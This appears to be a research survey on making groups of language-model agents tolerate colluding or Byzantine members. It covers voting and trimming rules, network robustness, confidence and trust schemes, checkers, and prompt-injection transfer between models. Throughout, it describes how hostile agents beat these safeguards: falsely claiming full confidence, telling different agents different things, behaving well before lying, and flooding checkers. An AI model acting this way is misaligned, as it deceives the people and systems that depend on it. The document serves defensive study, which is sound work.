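| 0.5 | Off | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.5 | On | – | 100 | 100 |
| 0.7 | Off | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | On | – | 100 | 90 |

Ten runs are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the effect of the filter is clear. With six colluders and no filter, every run failed, even with 20 or 30 rounds instead of 10.

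The filter also worked when the designer overestimated the number of colluders. With f set to six, every run succeeded, whether there were four colluders, two or none. Without the filter, even groups with no colluders succeeded only 60% of the time. Trimming thus helped honest agents agree, probably because it left them a narrower range of numbers to choose from.

Agreement stayed close to 100% even when colluders made up more than a third of the group. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some attack defeats any given protocol. The colluders did not know about the filter, and they pushed towards the extremes, which it removes. They also split their efforts between high and low numbers, while the filter removed enough values at each end to remove every colluder's value.

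The colluders also sent everyone the same number, whereas the proof depends on their sending different numbers to different agents. That kind of lie can keep a group of six from ever agreeing. Two honest agents hold 10, two hold 40, and two colluders send 10 to the agents at 10 and 40 to the agents at 40. Each honest agent takes all six numbers, including its own, discards the two lowest and two highest, and averages the rest. An agent at 10 sees four 10s and two 40s, so it keeps two 10s and stays at 10. An agent at 40 sees two 10s and four 40s, so it keeps two 40s and stays at 40.

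Adding a fifth honest agent at 10 makes seven agents, which is 3f + 1 for two colluders. An agent at 40 now sees three 10s and four 40s. After trimming, it has one 10 and two 40s, so it moves to 30, and in later rounds it keeps moving closer to 10.

The hostile agents in the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues couldn't send different messages to different agents either. The failures in both studies therefore come from how the models behave, not from the one-third limit. If every agent receives the same list, they can all agree in one round by having software take the median, however many of them collude. With too many colluders, though, the attacker can choose the result.

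### When agents read only a few others

A fully connected group of ten agents has 45 pairs that exchange messages, and a group of a hundred has 4,950. Large systems therefore often let each agent read only a few others. An attacker can then do more damage by choosing the right agents to corrupt.

In a star network of ten agents, one central agent exchanges messages with the other nine, which have no other contacts. The central agent can outvote one compromised outer agent, but an attacker who controls the centre decides every message the other nine receive, so the breakdown point is 1/10. A system in which a manager collects all the answers is a star, so the limit of one half for medians holds only if the manager is trusted.

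A chain in which each agent passes its work to the next has the same breakdown point, because any agent can replace the message before passing it on. If messages travel both ways, a colluder in the middle can mislead each half about the other. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) compares such attacks with random faults. A random fault hits a particular agent with probability 1/n, so a critical agent in a large network will rarely fail by accident, but an attacker can target it directly. Tests that corrupt randomly chosen agents can therefore make a star look much safer than it is.

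*Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* shows that agreement without signatures in the presence of f colluders requires a network connectivity of at least 2f + 1, meaning at least 2f + 1 separate paths between any two agents. If there are only 2f paths and colluders control f of them, the receiver gets f copies of one message and f copies of another and cannot tell which is true.

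Agents that trim what they receive and know only their own neighbours can fail to agree even when the network has enough paths between them. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) shows this with a network whose ten-agent version has two teams of five. Every agent exchanges messages with its four teammates and one counterpart in the other team. The connectivity is five, which should be enough to tolerate two colluders. Suppose everyone in one team starts at 10, everyone in the other starts at 40, and each agent discards the highest and lowest values among its neighbours. An agent at 10 sees four 10s and one 40, so it discards the 40. An agent at 40 likewise discards the only 10 it sees. The teams never agree, even though nobody is colluding.

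Trimming works only if outside information can reach at least one of any two separate groups of agents. A network is r-robust if, for any two such groups, at least one contains an agent with at least r neighbours outside its group. In the example, each agent has one neighbour outside its team, so the network is only 1-robust. A set of colluders is f-local if no honest agent has more than f of them as neighbours. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) developed the theory of trimming in such networks. The main result, as stated by Zhang and colleagues, is that honest agents that trim f values at each end and average the rest will converge if the colluders are f-local and the network is (2f + 1)-robust.

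The table below compares four networks of ten agents. Its last two columns give the most colluders that some protocol without signatures could tolerate and the most for which this theorem guarantees that trimming works.

| Network | Links | Connectivity | Robustness | Possible without signatures | Guaranteed with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Star | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
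| Two teams with counterparts | 25 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Everyone connected | 45 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so trimming may also work in networks that don't meet it. In the group of seven described above, two colluders could not stop the honest agents from converging, although that network is only 4-robust and the theorem requires 5-robustness. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a related condition that is necessary and sufficient when colluders must send every neighbour the same value.

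Because the f-local condition counts colluders per neighbourhood, a large network can tolerate many of them if they are spread out. An attacker who can choose which agents to corrupt will concentrate them around one honest agent. Twenty colluders in a network of a thousand agents are only 2%, but if three of them neighbour the same honest agent, the designer needs a 7-robust network.

Measuring robustness is hard in large networks. Zhang and colleagues proved that checking whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of two or more, so there is probably no fast method that always works. For ten agents, a program can check all 28,501 pairs of groups. Anand and Pappas used a similar exhaustive check on a sparser network and found that it met the condition for trimming with up to four colluders but not with five. Even without the filter, their agents usually reached agreement with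 up to four colluders present, and did so less often with more. The filter added little, which Anand and Pappas attribute to the network's existing robustness.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* uses (f + 1)-robust networks for written answers in its Self-Anchored Consensus method. The method needs fewer links because each agent discards at most f answers, the ones it rates lowest, instead of 2f.

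### Agreement by repeated averaging

In gossip protocols, agents average with their neighbours over and over. Each agent i updates its value by

new xᵢ = xᵢ − η Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where the sum runs over its neighbours j, wᵢⱼ is the weight of each link and η sets the size of the step. Without colluders, all the values converge to the group's average. But as with any plain average, a single colluder can move its neighbours anywhere, and they pass the error on.

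Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, worked out how much collusion such protocols can tolerate on networks of any shape. Their limit uses the algebraic connectivity μ of the honest part of the network, a number that is low when the network nearly falls into two pieces. If every link has weight 1 and no honest agent has more than b colluding neighbours, a guarantee based on μ is possible only when

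2b < μ.

In a fully connected network, μ equals the number of honest agents, so the condition becomes 2f < n − f, or f < n/3, which is the one-third limit again. If ten honest agents form the two teams with counterparts, μ is 2, and the condition fails as soon as any honest agent has one colluding neighbour. Two teams of fifty also have a μ of 2, because extra links within a team don't strengthen its connection to the other team.

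Gaucher and colleagues also designed a practical rule that limits how far each neighbour can pull an agent. The agent shortens any difference between its own value and a neighbour's that is longer than the 2b-th longest. They proved that this works when 4b < μ, which in a fully connected group allows fewer than a fifth of the agents to collude. A group of ten can therefore tolerate one colluder. They don't know whether a practical rule can reach the limit of one third.

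The proof guarantees only that the honest agents end up close to one another and not too far from their original average. For lists of numbers, keeping the result within the honest agents' convex hull is harder. Gaucher and colleagues cite a result that repeated averaging then requires at least (d + 2)f + 1 agents to tolerate f colluders, where d is the length of the list. With five scores, tolerating one colluder requires at least eight agents, one more than with a trusted aggregator.

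The same paper presents an attack that finds the weakest connection in the network and pushes apart the agents on either side of it. In a test with models learning to read handwritten digits, it did more damage to three robust rules than two earlier attacks did, while the new clipping rule held up well.

Whether more rounds help depends on what the colluders can do. Each round of robust gossip brings the honest agents closer together, but it also gives colluders another chance to shift the average, so the total error can grow. But *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) proves that resistance improves exponentially with the number of rounds when agents combine rankings. Its proof assumes that colluders falsify only their initial votes and then average honestly, though an attacker who controls an agent throughout has no reason to average honestly.

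### Chains, flat teams and hierarchies

Most systems of language model agents divide the work instead of averaging numbers. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared six such systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. They made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

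Performance fell by 23.7% in chains and by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to one another. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchies, where a higher-level agent makes the final decision. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the higher-level agent seeing several versions of an answer, which makes one agent's mistake easier to notice.

The comparison probably makes hierarchies look safer than they are. In both hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was a subordinate and the agent that gave the final answer was honest, as in a star with an honest centre. When Huang and colleagues corrupted agents that assign work to others, scores fell further. In MetaGPT, a chain modelled on a software company, the programming score was 26.8 out of 100 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In Camel, a team of two, it was 29.3 with a fault in the agent doing the work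 and 25.3 with a fault in the agent giving instructions.

The choice of tasks may also have favoured hierarchies. One of the two chains and one of the two flat teams did only programming, where errors did the most damage, while both hierarchies did all four tasks. The share of faulty agents also varied, from one in five to one in two. None of the faulty agents adapted to the system they were in, so the figures are better evidence of how these structures handle errors than of how they handle attacks.

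In a chain of three agents tested by Huang and colleagues, a faulty coder lowered the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. They brought the score back to 75.0 by telling every agent to challenge messages that looked wrong and adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages. But the inspector can change everything the other agents read, so an attacker who controlled it would not need to control any other agent.

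## Can a group survive when most of its agents are corrupt?

When half of a group may be colluding, no rule that uses only the agents' reports can guarantee a good result. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that gives right answers when six of seven agents are Byzantine, but the six in its experiments were weaker models trying to answer correctly. The method failed in a later test with one dishonest agent.

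### Weighting answers by confidence

The method, CP-WBFT, gives more influence to agents that are more confident. It can simply ask each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 1 along with its answer, or it can use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Zheng and colleagues trained the probes on earlier answers that they knew to be right or wrong. On new questions, the best probes were right about 84% to 85% of the time in school mathematics and 93% to 95% in a test of which requests are safe to answer.

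Each agent first adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than itself. The group then returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. The table gives percentages for seven agents that can all read one another.

| Confidence measure and task | Agents right at first | Agents right at the end | Group answer right |
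|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, mathematics | 70.0 | 90.0 | 90 |
| Stated, safety | 25.7 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Probe, mathematics | 14.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe, safety | 14.3 | 100 | 100 |

Zheng and colleagues did not instruct the agents they call Byzantine to attack. These agents were prompted to act as helpful assistants and, for mathematics, to solve the problem step by step. They differed from the honest agent only in their model, which was GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-4o-mini in the tests of stated confidence and Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 in the tests of the probe.

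Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. In the probe tests, the starting accuracy was 14.3%, or one in seven, as it would be if the stronger model were always right and the six weaker agents always wrong. In the mathematics test with stated confidence, the starting accuracy was 70%, so about five of the seven agents were right at the start, including most of the "Byzantine" ones.

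The experiments therefore measure how well a group can find its best member when the others are weak but sincere. Colluders, however, can claim any confidence they like. A colluder that gives an answer nobody else gives and reports a confidence of 1 beats every answer whose supporters average less than 1, so the breakdown point with stated confidence is 1/n, the same as for the mean. The probe is harder to fool, but the system has to read the activations of every agent's model, and an agent running on an attacker's computer can send false activations.

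### One false report of confidence

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues tested CP-WBFT with one attacker that always reported a confidence of 1. The attacker sent an answer that a weak model had given to a different question, and made no effort to be persuasive. The other six agents were honest; four ran on GPT-5 and two on the weaker GPT-4o.

On 30 commonsense questions, with all seven agents connected, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. This average counts the attacker as always wrong, so the six honest agents' accuracy fell from about 81% to 17%. When smaller models were tested on competition problems, one attacker reduced the honest agents' accuracy to zero.

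Lee and colleagues also put four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, alongside three attackers. Before exchanging messages, the honest agents solved every problem from HMMT, a mathematics competition. After CP-WBFT, a majority of them was right on only 10% of the problems, compared with 93.3% after the method Lee and colleagues propose.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Their method makes each agent judge what it reads instead of trusting the sender's confidence. It works as follows:

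1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. The scoring prompt tells it to solve the problem independently and compare the results.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours and scores the answers it receives in the same way.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. The designer sets F to the number of unreliable neighbours an agent may have.
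4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and revises its own. Its instructions are to prefer answers with high scores but keep its own if it believes that one is correct.

The agents repeat the last three steps for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With F = 3, it discards the answers scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. A trimmed mean would also discard the highest values, but this method keeps them because a high score is supposed to indicate quality. Each agent makes one call to a language model to answer the question and two more in every round, so ten agents need 130 calls for six rounds.

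The next table gives the percentage of questions that most of the honest agents answered correctly at the end, with all seven agents connected.

| Test | Attackers among seven | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 1 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| Difficult school mathematics | 1 | 49.0 | 78.0 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 1 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| HMMT 2025, competition mathematics | 3 | 10.0 | 93.3 |

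Lee and colleagues give two guarantees for networks that are (F + 1)-robust and in which no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours. Honest agents that make mistakes count as unreliable. Discarding answers never splits the network into isolated parts, and every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. A fully connected group of ten is 5-robust, so F can be at most 4, and the guarantees don't cover a corrupt majority.

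The second guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the reader's own scores. If the reader gives a right answer 0.2 and a wrong answer 0.3, the wrong answer can pass the filter. The proof also seems to need the reader to be reliable. An agent that gives its own poor answer 0.1 discards only answers below 0.1, so it would keep a colluder's answer at 0.15 even if every reliable neighbour's answer scored 0.9.

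Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and stay wrong. They tested only groups of seven or nine, on questions that took a single reply, against one form of attack. It exploited CP-WBFT's trust in stated confidence, which Self-Anchored Consensus ignores. The attackers also answered a different question from the one asked, and such answers should be easy to reject. The test would be much harder if colluders wrote plausible false answers, like those that misled the evaluators in DecentLLMs.

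The HMMT result also shows that the agents would have done better without discussion. All four honest agents began with the right answer on every problem, so a plain vote on the first answers would have been right each time, by at least four votes to three.

### A record of past answers

To withstand a corrupt majority, a system needs information beyond the agents' current reports, such as a way to check answers, the identity of an honest agent, or a record of how each agent did on earlier questions.

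*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses how much tracking each expert's past accuracy helps when half the group is corrupt. One of two experts is honest and predicts correctly with probability μ. The other knows the true outcome and tries to mislead a forecaster, who takes a weighted average of the two predictions. After each round, the forecaster learns the outcome and reduces the weight of any expert that was wrong.

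*Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) distinguishes an attacker that fixes all its predictions in advance from one that sees the history before each prediction. The forecaster's average loss against the first attacker approaches 1 − μ, the error rate of the honest expert alone. Bayraktar and colleagues proved that the loss against the second can be higher, but no more than 1 − μ². If the honest expert is right 90% of the time, the loss approaches 0.10 against the first attacker and is at most 0.19 against the second. The second attacker gains by lying when its weight is high, then telling the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake and the weights recover. In the long run, the forecaster does best by setting the weights adaptively.

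Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, apply a similar idea to language model agents. Each agent starts with a credibility score such as 0.5. After every question, the system updates it by

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward),

where the reward runs from −1 for a bad group answer to 1 for a good one, the contribution measures the agent's part in producing that answer, and η sets the speed of learning. A coordinating model sees the scores when it combines later answers.

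In the main experiments, three of five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. On school mathematics, credibility scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% for groups using Qwen2.5. On a test of mathematics and statistics, groups with credibility scores stayed close to 31% accuracy with anywhere from one to four adversaries in five, while the methods without scores never exceeded 24%. The groups with scores withstood a hostile majority in the sense that adding adversaries hardly changed their accuracy, but they still got most questions wrong.

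Plain majority voting did better than credibility scoring on school mathematics, even when three in five agents were adversaries. One reason may be that the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, which a determined attacker would not do.

The extra information comes from an outside judge, GPT-4o mini, which assesses the group's answer and each agent's contribution. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced it with a small Llama model, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 groups on school mathematics fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini judged programming problems badly. Groups with credibility scores solved 12% to 16% of them, while a single Llama agent had solved 32% before any discussion. The researchers ask whether giving such tasks directly to a stronger judge might be more effective.

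### Attackers that behave well at first

A track record can also help an attacker, because an agent can earn trust and then abuse it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in groups with one attacker. The system's owner first asked ten questions with known answers and set each agent's trust score to the square of its accuracy. In later discussions, every message carried its sender's score, and the agents were told to follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority.

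The table shows the share of honest agents that the attacker moved from a right answer to a wrong one. It covers only questions that all the honest agents got right when there was no attacker.

| Model | No trust scores | Attacker always lies | Attacker answers the first ten correctly | The same attacker, with random checks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
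| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Trust scores worked well against an attacker that lied from the start. They were much worse than no defence against an attacker that waited before lying, because the honest agents had instructions to believe it. An attacker that gets all ten questions right has a trust score of 1, while an honest agent that gets eight right has 0.64.

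Abedini and colleagues then kept updating the trust scores on a random 20% of the later questions. This removed most of the damage, but for three of the five models the attacker still did better than it had without trust scores. They assume the attacker knows which questions set the initial scores, which they call the worst case. But an attacker that wants to corrupt only one decision would escape the later checks 80% of the time.

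*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) penalises bad behaviour more heavily than it rewards good behaviour. Each agent's trust is α/(α + β), where α grows with every safe action and β grows by a larger amount with every unsafe one. When trust falls below 0.3, the system replaces the agent with a clean copy. An agent that has built up trust can still do some harm before this happens. If an unsafe action counts ten times as much as a safe one, the system replaces an agent with a hundred safe actions only after detecting its 24th unsafe action.

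In a case study of 100 turns, the agent first attacked around turn 7 and the system removed it at turn 69. A separate check can block individual harmful instructions in the meantime. Honest agents also make mistakes, so removing agents after one failed check has a practical drawback. A stricter version that did this blocked slightly more attacks (94.8% against 92.4%) but completed fewer ordinary tasks (66.5% against 85.4%).

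DynaTrust's record of each agent can't protect a group when more than half its agents are corrupt, because a jury of other agents decides which suspicious actions were safe. Li and colleagues assume that most jurors are honest, and they acknowledge that colluders who dominate one area of expertise could approve one another's actions. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) calls behaving well before attacking "trust camouflage" and argues that checking every message will expose it. The check then has to recognise the first harmful message without help from the agent's record.

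### Answers that a program can check

Colluders matter much less when a program can check the answer. A formal proof verifier, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If ten agents each submit a proof and nine collude, the verifier rejects every invalid proof, and the group can return any proof that passes, whether or not an honest agent wrote it.

A sound checker prevents wrong answers however many agents collude, but the group can still fail by finding no answer. If each honest agent independently finds a proof with probability 0.3, a group with one honest agent succeeds 30% of the time and a group with three succeeds 66% of the time. Colluders can't lower these rates by voting, but they could flood the checker with submissions unless the system limits how many each agent may send.

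The designer has to write the formal statement that the agents must prove. If the agents translate the question themselves, a colluder can submit a valid proof of a different statement. Similarly, a program can pass every test and still do something harmful that no test covers.

Many checkers also make mistakes, which attackers can exploit by submitting many false answers. If a checker has an independent 1% chance of accepting each false answer, and the colluders submit a hundred different ones, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. The probes in CP-WBFT are also fallible, with error rates of 5% to 16% on ordinary mistakes and unknown rates on answers designed to fool them.

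### Returning several answers

Without a checker, a group with a corrupt majority may still be able to return a short list that includes a good answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies this approach, called list-decodable learning, in which a known share of the data is genuine and an attacker chooses the rest.

Suppose three of ten agents are honest and report 49, 50 and 51. The system doesn't know which three they are, but it can look for separate clusters of at least three reports. The seven colluders can form at most two more clusters, for example around 10 and 90. The system then lists the cluster centers, 10, 50 and 90, and one of these is close to the truth. In general, if a share α of the agents is honest and their reports lie close together, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of the required size. If the honest agents disagree widely, they may not form a cluster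 at all.

A few trusted reports can then select from the list. *Learning from Untrusted Data* calls this the semi-verified model. If a trusted agent gives a rough estimate of 60, the system picks the nearest candidate, which is the honest one at 50, and does better than the trusted estimate. But if colluders place a cluster at 65, the system picks that instead. When the answer is a single number, an attacker can therefore make this method worse than using the trusted estimate alone. The damage is limited because the chosen candidate is never farther from the trusted estimate than the honest candidate is, so it is at most twice as far from the honest candidate as the trusted estimate is.

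Selection is more useful with long lists of numbers, such as embeddings. One trusted embedding is a poor estimate of the true average because its errors add up over many coordinates. But when it is used to choose between two candidates, only its error along the line between them matters, and that error is small enough if the candidates are far apart. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that this approach can work with far fewer trusted points than dimensions. Earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists of candidates, so even the best candidate could have a large error, and the paper looks for more accurate methods.

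A trusted person can also help by checking a small sample. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider n workers who rate n items, where only a share α of the workers is reliable. A manager wants to keep nearly all the good items while letting in at most a share ε of bad ones. If a share β of the items is good, the number the manager has to rate is roughly proportional to

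1/(βε²).

With β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this is 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. It doesn't grow with the number of items or the share of workers who are corrupt. Each worker has to supply about 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings, which does depend on that share. With α = 0.3, that is about 740,000 ratings per worker, again without constants. This is only an upper bound, but it suggests the method suits large collections of items much better than a single decision by ten agents.

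*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that a system can learn a simple rule, such as a cut-off on a scale, even when most workers are adversarial and the honest ones make random mistakes.

When a group of ten agents disagrees, the simplest way to use these ideas is to show a person two or three candidate answers. The person has to be able to tell a good answer from a plausible false one, because colluders who hold a majority can write most of the candidates.

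## How should the tolerance of a real system be counted and measured?

The limits in the earlier sections count agents individually, as if an attacker had to compromise each one separately, but a single failure can affect many agents. A flaw in a language model affects every agent that runs on it, a company that turns hostile controls all the agents it operates, and a poisoned web page reaches every agent that reads it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an organisation can vet its own agents carefully and still be open to attack through a shared tool registry or a model trained on poisoned data. A number of colluders therefore means little until the designer has worked out which agents could be compromised together.

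### Listing what can fall together

Cryptographers describe this with an adversary structure, a list of the sets of participants that an attacker might control at the same time. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer introduced such lists in 1997 for secure computation, in which several parties compute a joint result from private inputs. The usual limit of f colluders is the special case in which the list contains every set of f or fewer agents.

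Hirt and Tschudi (2013) give the conditions that replace the headcount limits. No two sets on the list may together cover the whole group where the usual limit is f < n/2, and no three may where it is f < n/3.

Both conditions also apply to groups of agents. If two sets cover the group, they can act as the two camps, and no rule based only on the reports can tell them apart. If three sets cover it, they can act as the three computers, which cannot guarantee agreement without signatures when one is faulty.

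Suppose ten agents run on three models, with five on model A, three on B and two on C. A flaw in any one model gives the attacker every agent that runs on it. A flaw in A therefore gives the attacker half the votes, which a plain vote can't tolerate. But no two models together include all ten agents, so some other rule can tolerate a flaw in any one model. One such rule gives each model a single vote. The agents on each model agree on an answer among themselves, and the group takes a majority vote over the three answers. If A is corrupt, B and C still outvote it two to one, provided both are right.

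If each model gets one vote, an attacker who can take over individual agents needs only four to force a wrong answer (two of the three on B and both on C). In a plain vote among ten agents that would otherwise all be right, the attacker would need six.

A rule built from the list can handle both threats. The list contains the set of all five agents on A and every set of up to four agents, and the rule returns the answer whose opponents form a set on the list. If honest agents are always right, the right answer qualifies because only corrupt agents oppose it. No second answer can qualify, because every agent opposes at least one of the two answers and no two sets on the list cover the whole group. Honest mistakes undermine this guarantee because each one adds an opponent to the right answer.

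Without signatures or a trusted aggregator, three models are not enough, because together they cover the whole group. Moving one of C's two agents to a fourth model, D, fixes this, because one agent from each model can then run the four-agent protocol that tolerates one colluder. The group can then tolerate collusion by all five agents on A, although the headcount limit for ten agents is three.

The table shows how the answer changes with the list. "Possible" means that some rule can tolerate any single set on the list.

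| Models | What may fall together | With signatures or a trusted aggregator | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any one model | Possible | Impossible |
| 3 | Any one model, or all agents on B and C, which one company runs | Impossible | Impossible |
| 4 | Any one model | Possible | Possible |
| 4 | Any two models | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5 | Any two models | Possible | Impossible |
| 7 | Any two models | Possible | Possible |

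Hirt and Maurer's longer account, *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000), shows that for some lists the length of every secure protocol grows exponentially with the number of parties. This matters less for a group of ten agents, which has only 1,024 subsets.

### Attacks that work on several models

Whether the list should contain single models or pairs depends on how well attacks carry over from one model to another. Most of the evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

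*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get agents to do something harmful and conceal it. Each of the 13 models, most of them from late 2025, failed at least some of the time. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. But of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may make transfer look easier than it is.

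*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

So an attacker should practise on the strongest model in the group. Suppose an attack works on the strongest of three models and has an independent 44% chance of working on each of the other two. It then has a 69% chance of working on at least one of them, which gives the attacker control of two of the three votes. If the chance for each is 81%, this rises to 96%.

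Strings of odd-looking text that a program optimises against one model often fail against others. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), strings optimised on a small Qwen model worked on a larger Qwen model 25% to 36% of the time, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mixing model families is therefore a defence against such strings, but it seems a poor one against attackers that write ordinary language. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a language model trained to attack one frontier model also succeeded against others that were not used in its training.

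Mixing different models can still help when one agent is already hostile. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, ran debates among three agents and examined the questions that all the honest agents initially answered correctly. With two honest Llama agents and a hostile one, at least one honest agent ended up wrong on 31% of these questions. Replacing one of the honest Llama agents with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, cut this to 6%. With GPT-4.1 agents the rate fell by less, from 9.1% to 5.4% in mathematics and from 7.3% to 2.6% in science. Some of the improvement may come from gpt-oss-120b's skill rather than from the mix, because it may be the better solver and its answers count in the new figures.

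The added agent may itself be hostile. By the last round of the Llama debates, the honest agents were right 42% of the time without gpt-oss-120b, 71% with an honest copy of it and 22% with a hostile copy. On these figures, adding it raises the honest agents' expected accuracy if the chance that it is hostile is below 59%. The break-even point would be about 98% by Nilayam and colleagues' own measure, but that measure reflects only the share of changed answers that got worse, not how many answers changed.

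Mixing different models doesn't make their honest errors independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers. I am therefore wary of any tolerance figure that treats each model as a separate target. If an attacker writes persuasive text and can practise on several models, the list of models that could be compromised together should include pairs. Tolerating any pair requires at least five models with a trusted aggregator, or at least seven with neither a trusted aggregator nor signatures.

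### Who counts as a participant

Any list of agents assumes that the designer knows how many separate participants there are. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that this is hard to ensure, because one participant can pose as many. To prove that they are separate, a newcomer and an existing member must together do something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Even with such a test, an attacker with four times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as four members. In a group of ten participants, one such attacker holds 4 of 13 identities, and two hold 8 of 16, which is enough to defeat a median.

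The checks also have to happen simultaneously. If the group tests newcomers one after another, a single attacker can pass each test in turn and join as often as it likes. Colluders can also exploit a system where members vouch for newcomers. If a group of ten admits any agent that three members recommend, three colluders can bring in five more and hold 8 of 15 votes. Douceur concluded that a large open system needs some authority to certify identities.

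The problem is worse for language model agents, because a program can create thousands of them at almost no cost. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a reputation system that limits the influence of each new identity, but states that enough new identities can still outweigh established members. It recommends limiting how fast identities can appear and charging each operator a registration fee. Once operators are registered, a system can give each one a single vote, no matter how many agents that operator runs.

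### A procedure for measuring tolerance

Once the designer has a list, a test can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the kind of failure and the level that counts as breakdown, for example "the group returns the attacker's chosen answer on more than 10% of questions". Measure how often the same thing happens with no attacker.
2. State what the attacker knows and which sets of agents it could control.
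3. Start with one colluder and add one at a time. Search for the most harmful attack again at every step.
4. At each step, vary which agents collude and keep the worst case.
5. Run the worst attack again on new questions, and plot the failure rate against f with an interval around each point.

The third step needs a new search because an attack that suits one colluder may make little use of the other three. Old attacks can also make a defence look much stronger than it is. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero, and Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between scripted and adaptive attacks.

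Adding a colluder can't lower the true worst-case failure rate, because an attacker with three colluders can always tell one of them to behave honestly. If the measured rate falls, the search for the worst attack was too weak, the drop was due to chance, or something else changed.

The small sweep in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* changed the quality of the honest agents along with the number of attackers. Each additional attacker replaced a weaker honest agent, so the remaining honest agents were better on average. With CP-WBFT, which relies on stated confidence, the honest majority was right on 37% of problems with one attacker, 43% with two and 60% with three. This rise is weak evidence that extra attackers help the group, also because the sweep had only 30 problems and every attacker used the same fixed behaviour.

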